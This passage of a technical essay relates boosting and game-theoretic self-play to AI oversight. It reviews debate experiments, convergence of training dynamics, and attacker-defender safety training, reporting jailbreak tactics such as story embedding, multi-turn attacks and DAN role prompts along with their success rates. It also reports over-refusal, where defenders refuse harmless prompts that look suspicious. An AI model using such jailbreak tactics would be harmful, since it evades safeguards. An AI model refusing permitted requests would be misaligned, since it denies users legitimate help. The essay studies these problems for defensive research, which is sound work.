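All three versions raised the share of correct verdicts, but only the combination did so significantly (*p* = 0.045, one-tailed). The combination also reduced the number of debates in which the judge gave no answer (*p* = 0.035).

This is weak evidence. A two-tailed test would give a *p*-value of about 0.09, and even the one-tailed result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. With 100 questions per condition and accuracy near one half, a difference must reach about 12 percentage points to be significant on the one-tailed test, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect or exaggerate one it found.

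The link to the theory is also loose, because the debaters did not train or compute best responses to a long history of play. They saw noisy scores during a single debate. The judge nearly always asked to continue until it was reminded in the last round that it had to decide, so the noise may have helped by giving an indecisive judge more varied arguments. That could be useful in practice, but it would provide little evidence about whether self-play reaches an equilibrium.

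### Averages that converge and strategies that do not

Low regret for both players guarantees only that the average of their strategies over all rounds is close to an equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that, with this update, the strategies in individual rounds move away from the equilibrium when the equilibrium gives every move a positive probability.

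The table shows this for the hide-and-check game. Both players use multiplicative weights with β = 1/2 and see each other's probabilities after every round. The critic starts by checking the left half 60 percent of the time, and the debater starts at 50 percent. The last two columns show an "optimistic" version of the method, which counts the most recent round twice when setting the next probabilities.

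| Rounds played | Critic checks left | Debater hides left | Critic, optimistic | Debater, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 49% | 37% | 44% | 43% |
| 10 | 33% | 52% | 47% | 55% |
| 15 | 54% | 71% | 54% | 51% |
| 20 | 76% | 45% | 50% | 47% |

With the ordinary method, the players circle the equilibrium. At first the critic checks the left half more often than the right, so the debater moves the flaw to the right. The critic then shifts its checks to the right, and the debater moves the flaw back. Each player reacts to the other's previous position, so they overshoot, and each circle is wider than the last.

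Over the 20 rounds, the critic checks the left half with an average probability of 51 percent, and the debater hides the flaw there with an average probability of 53 percent. Both averages are close to equilibrium. But if a developer kept only the final critic, a new debater could win 76 percent of the debates by always hiding the flaw on the right. Against the average critic, it could win only about 51 percent.

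Bailey and Piliouras measure distance from the equilibrium by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and prove that this distance never falls. Plotting the players' log-odds as the coordinates of a point shows why this holds in the hide-and-check game. The points at a given distance from the equilibrium form a closed convex curve. Each update moves the point along a tangent to its curve, which takes it outside the curve and so farther from the equilibrium.

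Making the steps smaller over time does not remove the effect, and the same paper shows that it also occurs with gradient methods and in networks of more than two players. Average regret can still go to zero while the strategies move away from the equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019) showed this in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* for online gradient descent with steps of constant size, in games with two moves per player.

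### Cycling in AdaBoost

AdaBoost has the same property, but it is harmless there. In the first section's example with three rules and three cases, the weights never settle down. With further rounds, they approach a repeating pattern:

| Latest rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 19% | 31% |
| B | 31% | 50% | 19% |
| C | 19% | 31% | 50% |

Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire (2004) proved in *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* that the weights in this example always converge to one of two such cycles, which use the rules in opposite orders. Over either cycle, the weight on each case averages one third, which is the opponent's equilibrium strategy. The three rules end up with equal votes, which is the learner's equilibrium strategy. The final vote therefore has the largest possible margins, although the weights are never in equilibrium.

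When some vote gets every case right, the weights can't converge to a fixed point. Each update leaves the latest rule with an error of 1/2. If the weights stopped changing, that rule would already have had an error of 1/2 when the weak learner chose it. But we assume the weak learner can always find a rule with a lower error.

Cycling doesn't always lead to the best vote. Rudin and colleagues built an example with eight rules and eight cases in which AdaBoost cycles and its margins stay below the maximum. They also found signs of chaos in another example, where small changes in the starting weights led to different behaviour. But cycles were so common in their experiments that Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked in 2012 whether AdaBoost always ends up cycling if it picks the best rule each round.

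*Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) shows by counterexample that AdaBoost does not always settle into a cycle. The counterexample has 2,500 cases and eight rules, and for every weighting of the cases, at least one rule has an error of at most 40 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the construction, while Claude Opus 4.6 criticised its attempts and suggested directions. Exact computer arithmetic confirmed the calculations in the proof.

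The counterexample combines two small boosting problems. AdaBoost runs in bursts of five rounds, each spent on whichever problem has the larger edge. Each burst brings that problem closer to a common cycle, multiplying its distance from the cycle by about 0.31 for the first problem and 0.45 for the second. To keep the two in balance, the first problem's share of the bursts has to approach an irrational number, about 0.4026. A repeating pattern would make that share rational, so the weights never repeat.

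Wang notes that the averages can still converge despite this. *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) had already proved that, under certain conditions, the averages over time, the final vote and the margins all converge. Erratic weights are tolerable in boosting because the user relies only on the final vote, which averages over the whole run. Developers who deploy only the final model from self-play don't get this averaging.

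### Methods whose final strategy converges

A method has last-iterate convergence if the strategies in the latest round approach an equilibrium without any averaging. The table for the hide-and-check game suggests that optimism can be enough for this. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves last-iterate convergence for optimistic multiplicative weights. The extra weight on the latest round works as a crude forecast of the opponent's next move, so each player overshoots less.

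However, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, cite a 2024 proof that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, depending on the game. Their method avoids the problem by having each player play the running average of another algorithm's strategies. Payoffs in these games are proportional to the opponent's probabilities, so each player can use two successive rounds to work out what that algorithm would have observed, and then update it. The latest strategy is therefore already an average, and its distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (ln *d*)/*T*, where *d* is the number of moves available to the player with more of them.

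For *d* = 2²⁰⁰ moves, ln *d* is only about 139, but the result assumes that after each round a player learns how every possible move would have done. A debater learns only whether the argument it made won. With this feedback, the method of Cai and colleagues has a bound of order (*d*/*T*)^(1/5) after *T* rounds, which depends on a power of *d* instead of its logarithm. Getting within 0.1 of equilibrium takes about 100,000 × *d* rounds, which is ten million with 100 moves and far beyond any computer with 2²⁰⁰. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves the dependence on *T* to *T*^(−1/4) for a broader class of games. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies players who also see the opponent's move, which is closer to debate. A useful guarantee for language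 would still need a way to generalise from one sentence to similar ones.

Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy. This pulls the players inwards and stops the circling, but they then converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. With a weak penalty, that equilibrium is close to the original game's but takes longer to reach. Language model training often includes such a penalty, for moving away from the original model.

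Researchers have started to use these methods to train language models on human preferences. In Nash learning from human feedback, two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and each tries to give the answer that people would prefer. Their chances of being preferred add up to one, so the game has the same structure as a zero-sum game. According to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026), ordinary no-regret self-play can find an equilibrium of this game, and some algorithms converge to it without mixing models from different rounds. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites magnetic preference optimization, which is designed to achieve last-iterate convergence when training language models.

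These results are encouraging for debate, but they do not establish that debate training can reach an equilibrium. In a preference game, each copy usually gives one answer, whereas debaters reply to each other over several turns. The convergence theorems also assume that a player can choose the probability of each move freely, but a network can change those probabilities only by changing its weights, which also affects its replies to many other prompts.

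### The final checkpoint and the cost of a mixture

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved during training. If self-play circles the equilibrium, the quality of the final checkpoint depends on where in the circle training stopped. A developer might see it do well against the current opponent but much worse against a new opponent, like the critic that ended up checking the left half 76 percent of the time.

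The direct solution is to keep many checkpoints and draw one at random for each conversation. By the calculation behind the hard-core lemma, (ln *N*)/(2ε²) checkpoints drawn at random from the full mixture are enough to come within ε of its performance against each of *N* opposing moves. Averaging the checkpoints' weights instead is not reliable, because a network with averaged weights does not generally behave like the average of the networks.

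For 1,000 known types of attack and ε = 0.1, that is 346 checkpoints. If each has 70 billion 16-bit weights, together they take up about 48 terabytes. Only one runs for each reply, so the computation per reply stays the same, but the operator has to keep all of them ready for use. If the attacks include every possible message made of 200 binary choices, the number rises to 6,932. These are worst-case figures, and a small mixture may be enough, as in the hide-and-check game, where two deterministic critics would do.

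A mixture of checkpoints suits a critic in debate training better than a defender that has to refuse harmful requests. A debater's reward depends on how often the critic catches it, so a randomly drawn critic gives it the right incentive. But an attacker can often try again. If one of the defender's 20 checkpoints gives a harmful reply to some prompt, an attacker who sends that prompt in 14 separate conversations has about an even chance of drawing that checkpoint at least once.

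Training one new model to imitate replies sampled from the mixture would use fewer resources. But the imitation would have to be accurate on the cases where the checkpoints disagree, which are the ones that made a mixture necessary.

Developers can also measure how far the final checkpoint is from equilibrium by freezing it, training a new opponent against it, and seeing how much better the new opponent does than the old one. Cai and colleagues use the total gap, which is the sum of what both players could gain in this way. After 20 rounds of the hide-and-check game, the total gap is 0.32 for the final strategies, 0.04 for the averages, and 0.03 for the final strategies of the optimistic method.

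Such a test can more easily show that a model is far from equilibrium than that it is close. In the prover-estimator example, both players had to be within about 0.0006 of their best rewards. Measuring a win rate with a standard error that small takes about 700,000 debates. To show that a model is close, the new opponent must also find the best available strategy. If it finds no weakness, the final model may be near equilibrium, or the training method may have missed the same weakness twice.

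## Does training attackers and defenders together find and fix the hard cases?

An attacker model has to search for hard cases because it has no list to check, as a boosting algorithm does. The defender learns only from the prompts it receives, so any guarantee covers only what the attacker has searched. Three teams have trained attacker and defender language models together and report large gains on standard tests, but the gains shrink against attacks unlike those in training.

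### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, a single language model plays both attacker and defender under different instructions. Training uses 26,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, from the public WildJailbreak collection. The attacker rewrites half of the prompts, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. Both players reason in private before they write. A separate classifier, WildGuard, labels the prompts and replies, and these labels determine the rewards.

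The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on 14 benchmarks (11 fixed sets of prompts and three automated attackers). The table shows some of the results before and after training. The first three columns of figures give attack success, the share of attacks that get a harmful reply.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Disguised harmful requests | Attacks over several turns | Suspicious-looking harmless prompts answered |
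|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2% → 0.5% | 86.6% → 53.9% | 88% → 62% | 99.2% → 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.7% → 0.2% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 88% → 80% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.2% → 0.0% | 74.2% → 37.2% | 76% → 66% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% → 0.3% | 67.5% → 21.4% | Not reported | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 55.3% → 1.9% | 99.1% → 24.0% | Not reported | 99.2% → 80.6% |

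Liu and colleagues report that training cut attack success by up to 95 percent. That figure matches Llama's drop from 6.3 to 0.3 percent on plain requests, which it already refused nearly every time before training. Disguised requests still succeeded 21 to 54 percent of the time after training. Multi-turn attacks, which training never included, succeeded most often. The multi-turn test used only 50 harmful requests, so the 7B model's improvement from 44 successful attacks to 40 could be due to chance, as could the 14B model's improvement.

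The last column shows how well the penalty for refusing harmless prompts keeps the model from refusing everything. Liu and colleagues compared their method, Self-RedTeam, with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. Latent adversarial training brought attack success close to zero on several tests, but the resulting Llama model answered only 0.4 percent of 250 harmless questions. Self-RedTeam's penalty does not always prevent over-refusal. When the players could not reason in private, Llama answered only 52.8 percent of harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

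### Training one player at a time

To test whether training both players together matters, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. By the end of training, 86.3 percent of its attacks used the same tactic, embedding the request in a detailed story. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8 percent of attacks. The self-play attacks were also 17.8 percent more diverse, measured by how similar their meanings were.

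Game theory predicts this collapse, because a player facing an opponent that never changes can do as well with one best move as with any mixture. Simple majority voting failed for a similar reason in Kearns's counterexample. The attacker trained alone also drifted from the requests it was supposed to disguise, keeping their original intent only about 60 percent of the time.

The other comparison is with a defender trained alone on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows attack success on three sets of disguised requests, first for this defender and then for the self-play defender.

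| Model | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% / 53.9% | 19.3% / 17.8% | 32.8% / 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% / 48.9% | 15.9% / 16.1% | 21.4% / 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% / 37.2% | 8.4% / 6.4% | 10.4% / 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% / 21.4% | 13.7% / 14.4% | 23.0% / 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 43.2% / 24.0% | 26.0% / 22.1% | 45.2% / 39.6% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for every model. On the other two sets, it made little difference except for the model that started without refusals. WildJailbreak also supplied the prompts that the attacker rewrote, so the advantage is largest on the test closest to the training data. Self-play used 50 percent more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

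### A best reply to every prompt

Using one model for both roles creates a conflict, because the same weights have to get better at writing attacks and at refusing them. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. The attacker first learned 20 rewriting tactics from worked examples, since an ordinary model often refuses to write attacks. Training then alternated between the defender and the attacker, updating each one while the other was frozen.

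Wen and colleagues also changed the definition of equilibrium. Because the defender sees the attacker's prompt before replying, they use subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender's reply to be the best available for every possible prompt. If a refusal always scores at least zero, the best reply does too. A defender that plays optimally never samples anything worse than the best reply, so every reply it might give is safe. This closes the gap that sampled replies leave in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

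However, this argument doesn't use the attacker. The new definition assumes that the defender replies optimally even to prompts the attacker never sends, which assumes away the difficulty of finding the hard cases. In training, the defender improves only on the prompts it meets and those it generalises to.

On the 7B Qwen model, MAGIC cut the success rate of disguised requests in one benchmark from 36.5 to 2.3 percent, while the rate for the released Self-RedTeam model was 25.5 percent. Why MAGIC works is less clear from an experiment with different attackers. The fourth column below is Youden's J, which here is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered minus the attack success rate on harmful ones.

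| Attacker during training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts answered, WildJailbreak | J | Harmless prompts answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety game (original model) | 70.1% | 99.2% | 0.29 | 94.0% |
| None, only plain harmful requests | 12.7% | 49.6% | 0.37 | 99.6% |
| Taught tactics, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 0.79 | 81.2% |
| Ordinary model, not taught tactics | 8.0% | 87.6% | 0.80 | 88.8% |
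| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 0.77 | 94.5% |

Without any attacker, the defender learned to refuse half of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious. Training against any of the three attackers largely fixed this. Attacks succeeded more often against the full method than against the simpler versions, and its J was slightly lower. But it followed instructions better than either simpler version and refused fewer harmless prompts, especially in XSTest, a set of ordinary questions that sound dangerous. On this evidence, training against an adapting attacker mainly taught the defender when not to refuse.

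### Dropping the zero-sum assumption

In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins whenever the defender fails in any way. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker could therefore win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a proper refusal. This is easier than finding a real safety failure and teaches the defender little.

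The AdvGame system gives the attacker its own goal. When the attacker rewrites a harmful request, its reward increases with how fully the defender complies. When it rewrites a harmless one, its reward increases with how much the defender deflects, which means steering the user to safe related information. Gibberish doesn't win in either case. A rewritten prompt that changes the meaning of the original always loses to one that keeps it. The attacker and defender are separate models, and the judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one, because language models compare replies more reliably than they score them.

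On the 7B Qwen model, attack success fell from 69.6 to 8.5 percent on WildJailbreak and from 31.6 to 4.7 percent on HarmBench, with little loss of general ability. The Llama model became almost as robust on these tests, but the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it answered fell from 98.8 to 69.9 percent.

Attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6 percent when the attacker learned only to format its output correctly, compared with 8.5 percent when it also learned to attack better. This is clearer evidence than MAGIC's that an adapting attacker helps. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned 20 tactics, so adaptation may add most when the attacker starts out weak, though the two systems differ in many other ways. Two other design choices had larger effects. Attack success was 30.8 percent with a judge that scored replies one at a time, and 49.5 percent when the players trained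 on replies from the latest models instead of from a running average of each model's recent weights. The second result is consistent with the instability of final strategies in self-play.

AdvGame also shows how limiting the attacker can limit the defender. A penalty keeps its attacker close to ordinary, readable text. On the Qwen model, the success rates of two automated attacks that write readable prompts fell from 45.0 to 7.2 percent and from 48.8 to 10.0 percent. A third attack uses the defender's weights to search for strings of characters that need not make sense. Its success rate fell only from 61.6 to 25.3 percent. Paulus and colleagues say they designed the defence for readable attacks and suggest filtering out unreadable ones separately.

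### Checks with other judges

A defender's measured safety can depend heavily on which model judges its replies. Wen and colleagues used one classifier, Qwen3Guard, to train MAGIC and to score most of its tests. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, the attack success rate under Qwen3Guard was 25.0 percent for the original model and 1.9 percent for MAGIC. When GPT-4o judged replies to unmodified HarmBench requests, the rate was 25.6 percent for the original model and 13.4 percent for MAGIC, about seven times MAGIC's rate under Qwen3Guard.

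The two judges may apply different standards to the kinds of reply that trained defenders give. The defender could instead have learned to satisfy Qwen3Guard in particular, but the released Self-RedTeam model shows a similar split (4.7 against 19.4 percent) even though it trained with WildGuard.

Both teams also re-tested Self-RedTeam's 7B model on DAN, a set of prompts that ask a model to play a character without rules, and neither reproduced the fall in attack success that Liu and colleagues had reported. Liu and colleagues found a fall from 39.0 to 22.2 percent. Wen and colleagues measured 32.7 percent before training and 32.3 after it, and Paulus and colleagues measured 36.3 percent both times. Both teams did confirm large gains on WildJailbreak, and Liu and colleagues answer the concern about judges with several other benchmarks on which their models improved under independent scoring.

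### Why one defender may not be enough

Even if the attacker could find every possible attack, a single defender might not be able to learn from them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, studied classifiers whose inputs an attacker may alter. A classifier succeeds on a case only if it gives the right label to every allowed alteration of that case. Its robust error is the share of cases on which it fails.

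They prove that for some classes of rules, no learner that must return a rule from the class can guarantee a low robust error, however many cases it sees, even though the class contains a rule with no robust error. The class can be simple, with a VC dimension of 1, meaning that its rules cannot label any two cases in all four possible ways.

A small version of their construction shows the problem. Take 300 cases whose right label is "yes". Every rule says "yes" to all of them in their original form, but for 100 of the cases it says "no" to one altered version of each. No two rules are wrong about the same altered version. Suppose only 200 of the cases occur in practice, and some rule is right on every version of those. A learner that has seen 100 of them can choose a rule that is right on every version of those 100. That rule must fail on 100 of the 200 cases the learner hasn't seen, and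 the learner cannot know which of the unseen cases occur in practice. On average, the rule fails on 50 of the 200 cases that do occur, which is a robust error of 25 percent.

A majority vote of any three different rules, by contrast, makes no mistakes, because at most one of them is wrong about any altered version. Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works in principle for any class with a finite VC dimension and any set of allowed alterations. A learner that may return a vote can bring the robust error below any target with finitely many training cases. Their proof replaces each training case with all its allowed alterations, treating two alterations as the same if each candidate rule is either right on both or wrong on both. It then boosts until at least 5/9 of the vote is right on every alteration.

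A developer who deploys one network is like the learner that must return a single rule. The theorem establishes this problem only for some classes, and a large network may be able to reproduce a vote among smaller ones. But in those classes, a defender can keep failing on new prompts even when training data is unlimited and a perfect defender of the same design exists. The method that solves the problem requires the booster to have access to every alteration, which an attacker model cannot provide.

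### Boosting a defender that is rarely robust

Ordinary boosting can improve robustness if each rule withstands the attacker on more than half of the cases, whatever their weighting. Many systems fall short of that. When Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, took up the problem, the best image classifiers were right under small perturbations on about 66 percent of images in one standard dataset and 38 percent in another. They asked whether boosting could start from a learner that is accurate on unaltered cases but robust on only a small fraction β of them. Their algorithm works as follows:

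1. Train a predictor, which will be robust on at least a fraction β of the cases.
2. Let it answer an input only if it gives the same label to every original case that an attacker could have turned into that input. Otherwise it abstains.
3. Collect the cases on which an attacker can make every predictor so far abstain, and train the next predictor on those.
4. After the last round, arrange the predictors in order. The first one that does not abstain gives the answer.

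Each round covers at least a fraction β of what was left, so reaching a robust error of ε takes ln(2/ε)/β rounds. If the learner is robust on a tenth of the cases and the target error is 10 percent, that is 30 rounds. The number of rounds grows with 1/β rather than 1/β² because a predictor that abstains when unsure doesn't have to be outvoted.

The learner has to be robust to a larger set of attacks than the final system will face. It must give the same label to any two original cases that an attacker could turn into the same input. If the attacker can move an input by some distance, the learner has to withstand moves of twice that distance. Blum and colleagues prove that this requirement is unavoidable by showing that any learner with low robust error can be converted into one that meets it on nearly half of the cases. They also give an example in which a learner makes no errors on unaltered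 cases and is robust to the actual attacks on half of them, yet no method can bring the robust error below one half.

Applying this to language models is an inference, but the trained defenders in Liu and colleagues' multi-turn test resisted only 20 to 38 percent of the harmful requests, which is in the difficult range. If the theory carries over, more training against the same attacks might not be enough, and developers would need to train against an attacker with more freedom than the ones they expect to face. They could not use the algorithm itself, because nobody can list all the requests that someone might rewrite into a given prompt.

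### How far the attacker's search reaches

The theory of robust learning often assumes a much better attacker than any of these three systems has. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) defines a perfect attack oracle, which takes a rule and a case and either returns an alteration that defeats the rule or certifies that there is none. An attacker model can do only the first, so such an alteration may still exist when its search fails.

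Self-RedTeam's attacker searched a fairly narrow range of tactics. Liu and colleagues classified its attacks with a published list of 35 tactics, and five of them accounted for 99 percent. Its attacks were still much more varied than those of the attacker trained alone. With Llama, the attacker also refused to write roughly a quarter of its attacks, because the model's safety training carried over into its attacking role. The Qwen attackers almost never refused. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that MAGIC's search depends heavily on the attacker's initial training and the underlying model's ability.

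Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against one another. The attackers improved at first, then had increasing difficulty making progress, which the researchers interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium. An attacker that could no longer generate new kinds of attack would produce the same pattern. The results on multi-turn attacks point towards this second explanation, because at least one of ten attempts still succeeded for 85.4 percent of harmful requests after training, down from 94.9 percent before.

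Single attempts in that test succeeded 43.0 percent of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 99.6 percent of requests. The true figure is lower, so the defender consistently resists some requests, about one in seven. For the rest, the success rate per attempt understates the danger, since an attacker can try again.

All of these tests measure an edge against particular attackers. In Liu and colleagues' multi-turn version of the test, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, planned the attacks, so we can infer little from the results about what a more capable planner would achieve. Once developers release a defender, it also stops adapting while its attackers continue, which puts them in the position of the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained alone. That attacker hardly varied its tactics and didn't need to, because one tactic kept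 working against the fixed defender.

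## What happens when the hard cases are mislabelled?

If one tactic keeps working for an attacker, it may be exploiting a real weakness in the defender or only an error in the reward model. Developers who give extra weight to the cases a model keeps getting wrong face the same uncertainty, because mislabelled cases gain weight just as hard ones do.

AdaBoost quickly builds up weight on cases that its rules keep missing. Suppose every rule has a weighted error of 40 percent. Each round, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each correctly handled case by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, so a missed case becomes 1.5 times as heavy relative to a correctly handled one. After 20 rounds, a case that every rule misses is about 3,300 times as heavy as a case that every rule gets right.

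In each round, rescaling raises the missed cases from 40 to 50 percent of the total weight, so the weight of each missed case grows by a factor of 1.25. On a list of 1,000 cases with equal starting weights, one mislabelled case that every rule misses holds 8.7 percent of the weight after 20 rounds and 41 percent after 27. From then on, the weak learner can keep its error at or below 40 percent only by fitting the wrong label; otherwise it loses some of its edge. If ten of the 1,000 cases are mislabelled and every rule misses them, their combined weight passes 40 percent after 17 rounds.

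### Random noise and convex boosters

Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a large family of updates with less steep weights than AdaBoost's has the same weakness to mislabelled examples.

Let *z* be the weighted vote for a case's given label minus the weighted vote against it. AdaBoost in effect adds rules one at a time to reduce the sum of *e*^(−*z*) over all cases. LogitBoost does the same with the logistic loss, ln(1 + *e*^(−2*z*)), which rises much more slowly for badly misclassified cases. A convex potential booster is any method of this type whose loss function is smooth and convex, never increases, slopes downward at zero and approaches zero as *z* grows.

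Random noise at rate η flips each label independently with probability η. The theorem is that for every such cost function and every noise rate between 0 and 1/2, there is a list of four cases that some vote gets entirely right, but the vote that minimises the cost on the noisy labels gets two of them wrong.

The construction uses two rules that each return a number between −1 and 1, whose sign is the predicted label and whose size is the confidence. The correct label is "yes" for all four cases. The following values work for a noise rate of 10 percent and AdaBoost's loss function.

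| Case | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-margin case | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Penalizer (two copies) | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Rule 1 classifies every case correctly. Without noise, the booster can keep raising its vote for rule 1, and the loss falls towards zero. With noise, one in ten copies of the large-margin case has the label "no", and a large vote for rule 1 produces a very high loss on those copies. The booster therefore keeps that vote small, so the other three cases have scores close to zero and a high loss. It can reduce the loss by also voting for rule 2, since this raises the puller's score five times as fast as it lowers each penalizer's.

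The loss is lowest when the vote gives rule 1 a weight of about 1.27 and rule 2 a weight of about 2.01. Each penalizer then has a score of 0.05 × 1.27 − 0.05 × 2.01, or about −0.04, so the vote misclassifies both. Its loss is only 3 percent lower than that of the best vote using rule 1 alone, which makes no mistakes.

Long and Servedio also ran an experiment with ordinary yes-or-no rules. They generated 100 datasets of 4,000 cases with 21 features each, in which a majority vote of the features always gave the right label, and then flipped 10 percent of the labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33 percent for AdaBoost, 30 percent for LogitBoost and 27 percent for MadaBoost, a variant with a still milder loss function. The majority vote would have had an error of 10 percent, because it disagreed only with the flipped labels.

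Stopping early does not help, and neither does fixing a limit on the total vote in advance. But the theorem is a worst-case result. Its four cases are chosen to suit the noise rate and the cost function, so it does not imply that a little noise ruins boosting on every dataset. It also does not cover other kinds of boosters. Some arrange the rules in a branching program, where each rule's answer determines which rule comes next, and these provably tolerate any rate of random noise below one half. *BrownBoost* uses a non-convex cost function, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental evidence that it copes with random flips.

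### Later replies to the theorem

In 2015 Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues proposed keeping the cost convex but letting it go below zero. Their "unhinged" cost is 1 − *z*. If the size of the votes is limited, random noise does not change which vote minimises this cost. Long and Servedio replied in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) that the resulting vote can be wrong half the time even when all the labels are correct. The unhinged cost falls by the same amount whether the vote raises the score of a case that is already right or of one that is wrong, so the method never shifts weight to the missed cases. This makes it resistant to noise, but it also removes the part of boosting that corrects errors, and a weak learner can return the same rule in every round.

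Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, attribute the failure to the final classifier being a weighted sum of a few rules. Their booster also uses convex losses but can build other models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's data, it fails when it builds a weighted sum but finds the best possible predictor when it builds any of the other models, whatever the noise rate. A tree can treat the penalizers separately from the large-margin case, so the booster does not have to trade one against the other.

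This reply is encouraging for oversight, since a large neural network is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two rules. But Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees every possible case, with right and wrong labels in their true proportions, whereas a developer usually has one label per case. A flexible model can memorise a single wrong label, and extra weight on that label makes this more likely.

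All of these results concern random noise, but judges and reward models tend to repeat their mistakes. *ITBoost* (2026) tries to separate mislabelled cases from hard ones by how each case's errors change over the rounds. Random noise tends to produce irregular error sequences, while real difficulty tends to produce steady ones. According to the paper, systematic or adversarial noise also produces steady sequences, so the method cannot distinguish it from difficulty.

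### Limiting the weight of each case

Smooth boosting restricts the opponent to smooth distributions, in which no case may exceed a fixed cap. Bun, Carmosino and Sorrell (2020), in *Efficient, Noise-Tolerant, and Private Learning via Boosting*, give a version with a simple guarantee. The developer chooses a number κ between 0 and 1, and no case on a list of *n* may then have more than 1/(κ*n*) of the weight. After each multiplicative update, the algorithm scales up all the weights by a common factor and cuts back any that pass the cap. If the weak learner has an edge of γ on every weighting it receives, then after

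16 ln(1/κ) / γ²

rounds the final vote is right on all but a fraction κ of the listed cases. With 1,000 cases and an edge of 0.1, the choice of κ has these effects.

| κ | Most weight on one case | Rounds | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3,684 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 7,368 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 100% (no cap) | 11,052 | 1 |

If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the cap limits those cases to at most η/κ of the weight. A rule whose accuracy is 1/2 + γ on the true labels therefore loses at most η/κ in accuracy when the algorithm scores it on the given labels. Its apparent edge is at least γ − η/κ, and this lower bound is positive only if κ is greater than η/γ.

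This means even a few wrong labels can do a lot of harm when the edge is small. With one percent of labels wrong and an edge of 0.1, κ must be above 10 percent. Setting it to 20 percent leaves an apparent edge of 0.05, and training then takes about 10,300 rounds. The final vote may disagree with 20 percent of the given labels and be wrong about up to 21 percent of the true ones. These are worst-case figures.

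A developer who wants a low final error can tolerate very few wrong labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) states this for malicious noise, where an adversary may replace some of the training cases with arbitrary ones. If the weak learner tolerates a noise rate of η, smooth boosting produces a strong learner that tolerates a rate proportional to ηε, where ε is the target error. Ignoring constants, a weak learner that tolerates 10 percent bad data would yield a strong learner with one percent error only if no more than about 0.1 percent of the data is bad.

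*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) restricts the opponent differently. The opponent may invent any distribution of cases and labels, as long as each rule's average agreement with the labels stays within λ of its average on the training data. With 10,000 cases, the default λ is 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The opponent can't concentrate weight on one odd case if that would noticeably change a rule's apparent accuracy. The paper's error bound covers deliberate tampering as well as random flips, and the extra error grows in proportion to twice the share of wrong labels (plus terms for sampling error and λ). The extra error also grows with the distance between the votes learned with and without noise, so the bound can be loose when noise changes the votes a lot.

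### Agnostic boosting

Capping the weights still assumes that some rule has an edge on every permitted weighting. Agnostic boosting makes no assumption about the labels. In return it promises less. The final classifier has an error of at most

(error of the best rule in a reference class) + ε

where standard boosting promises an error of at most ε.

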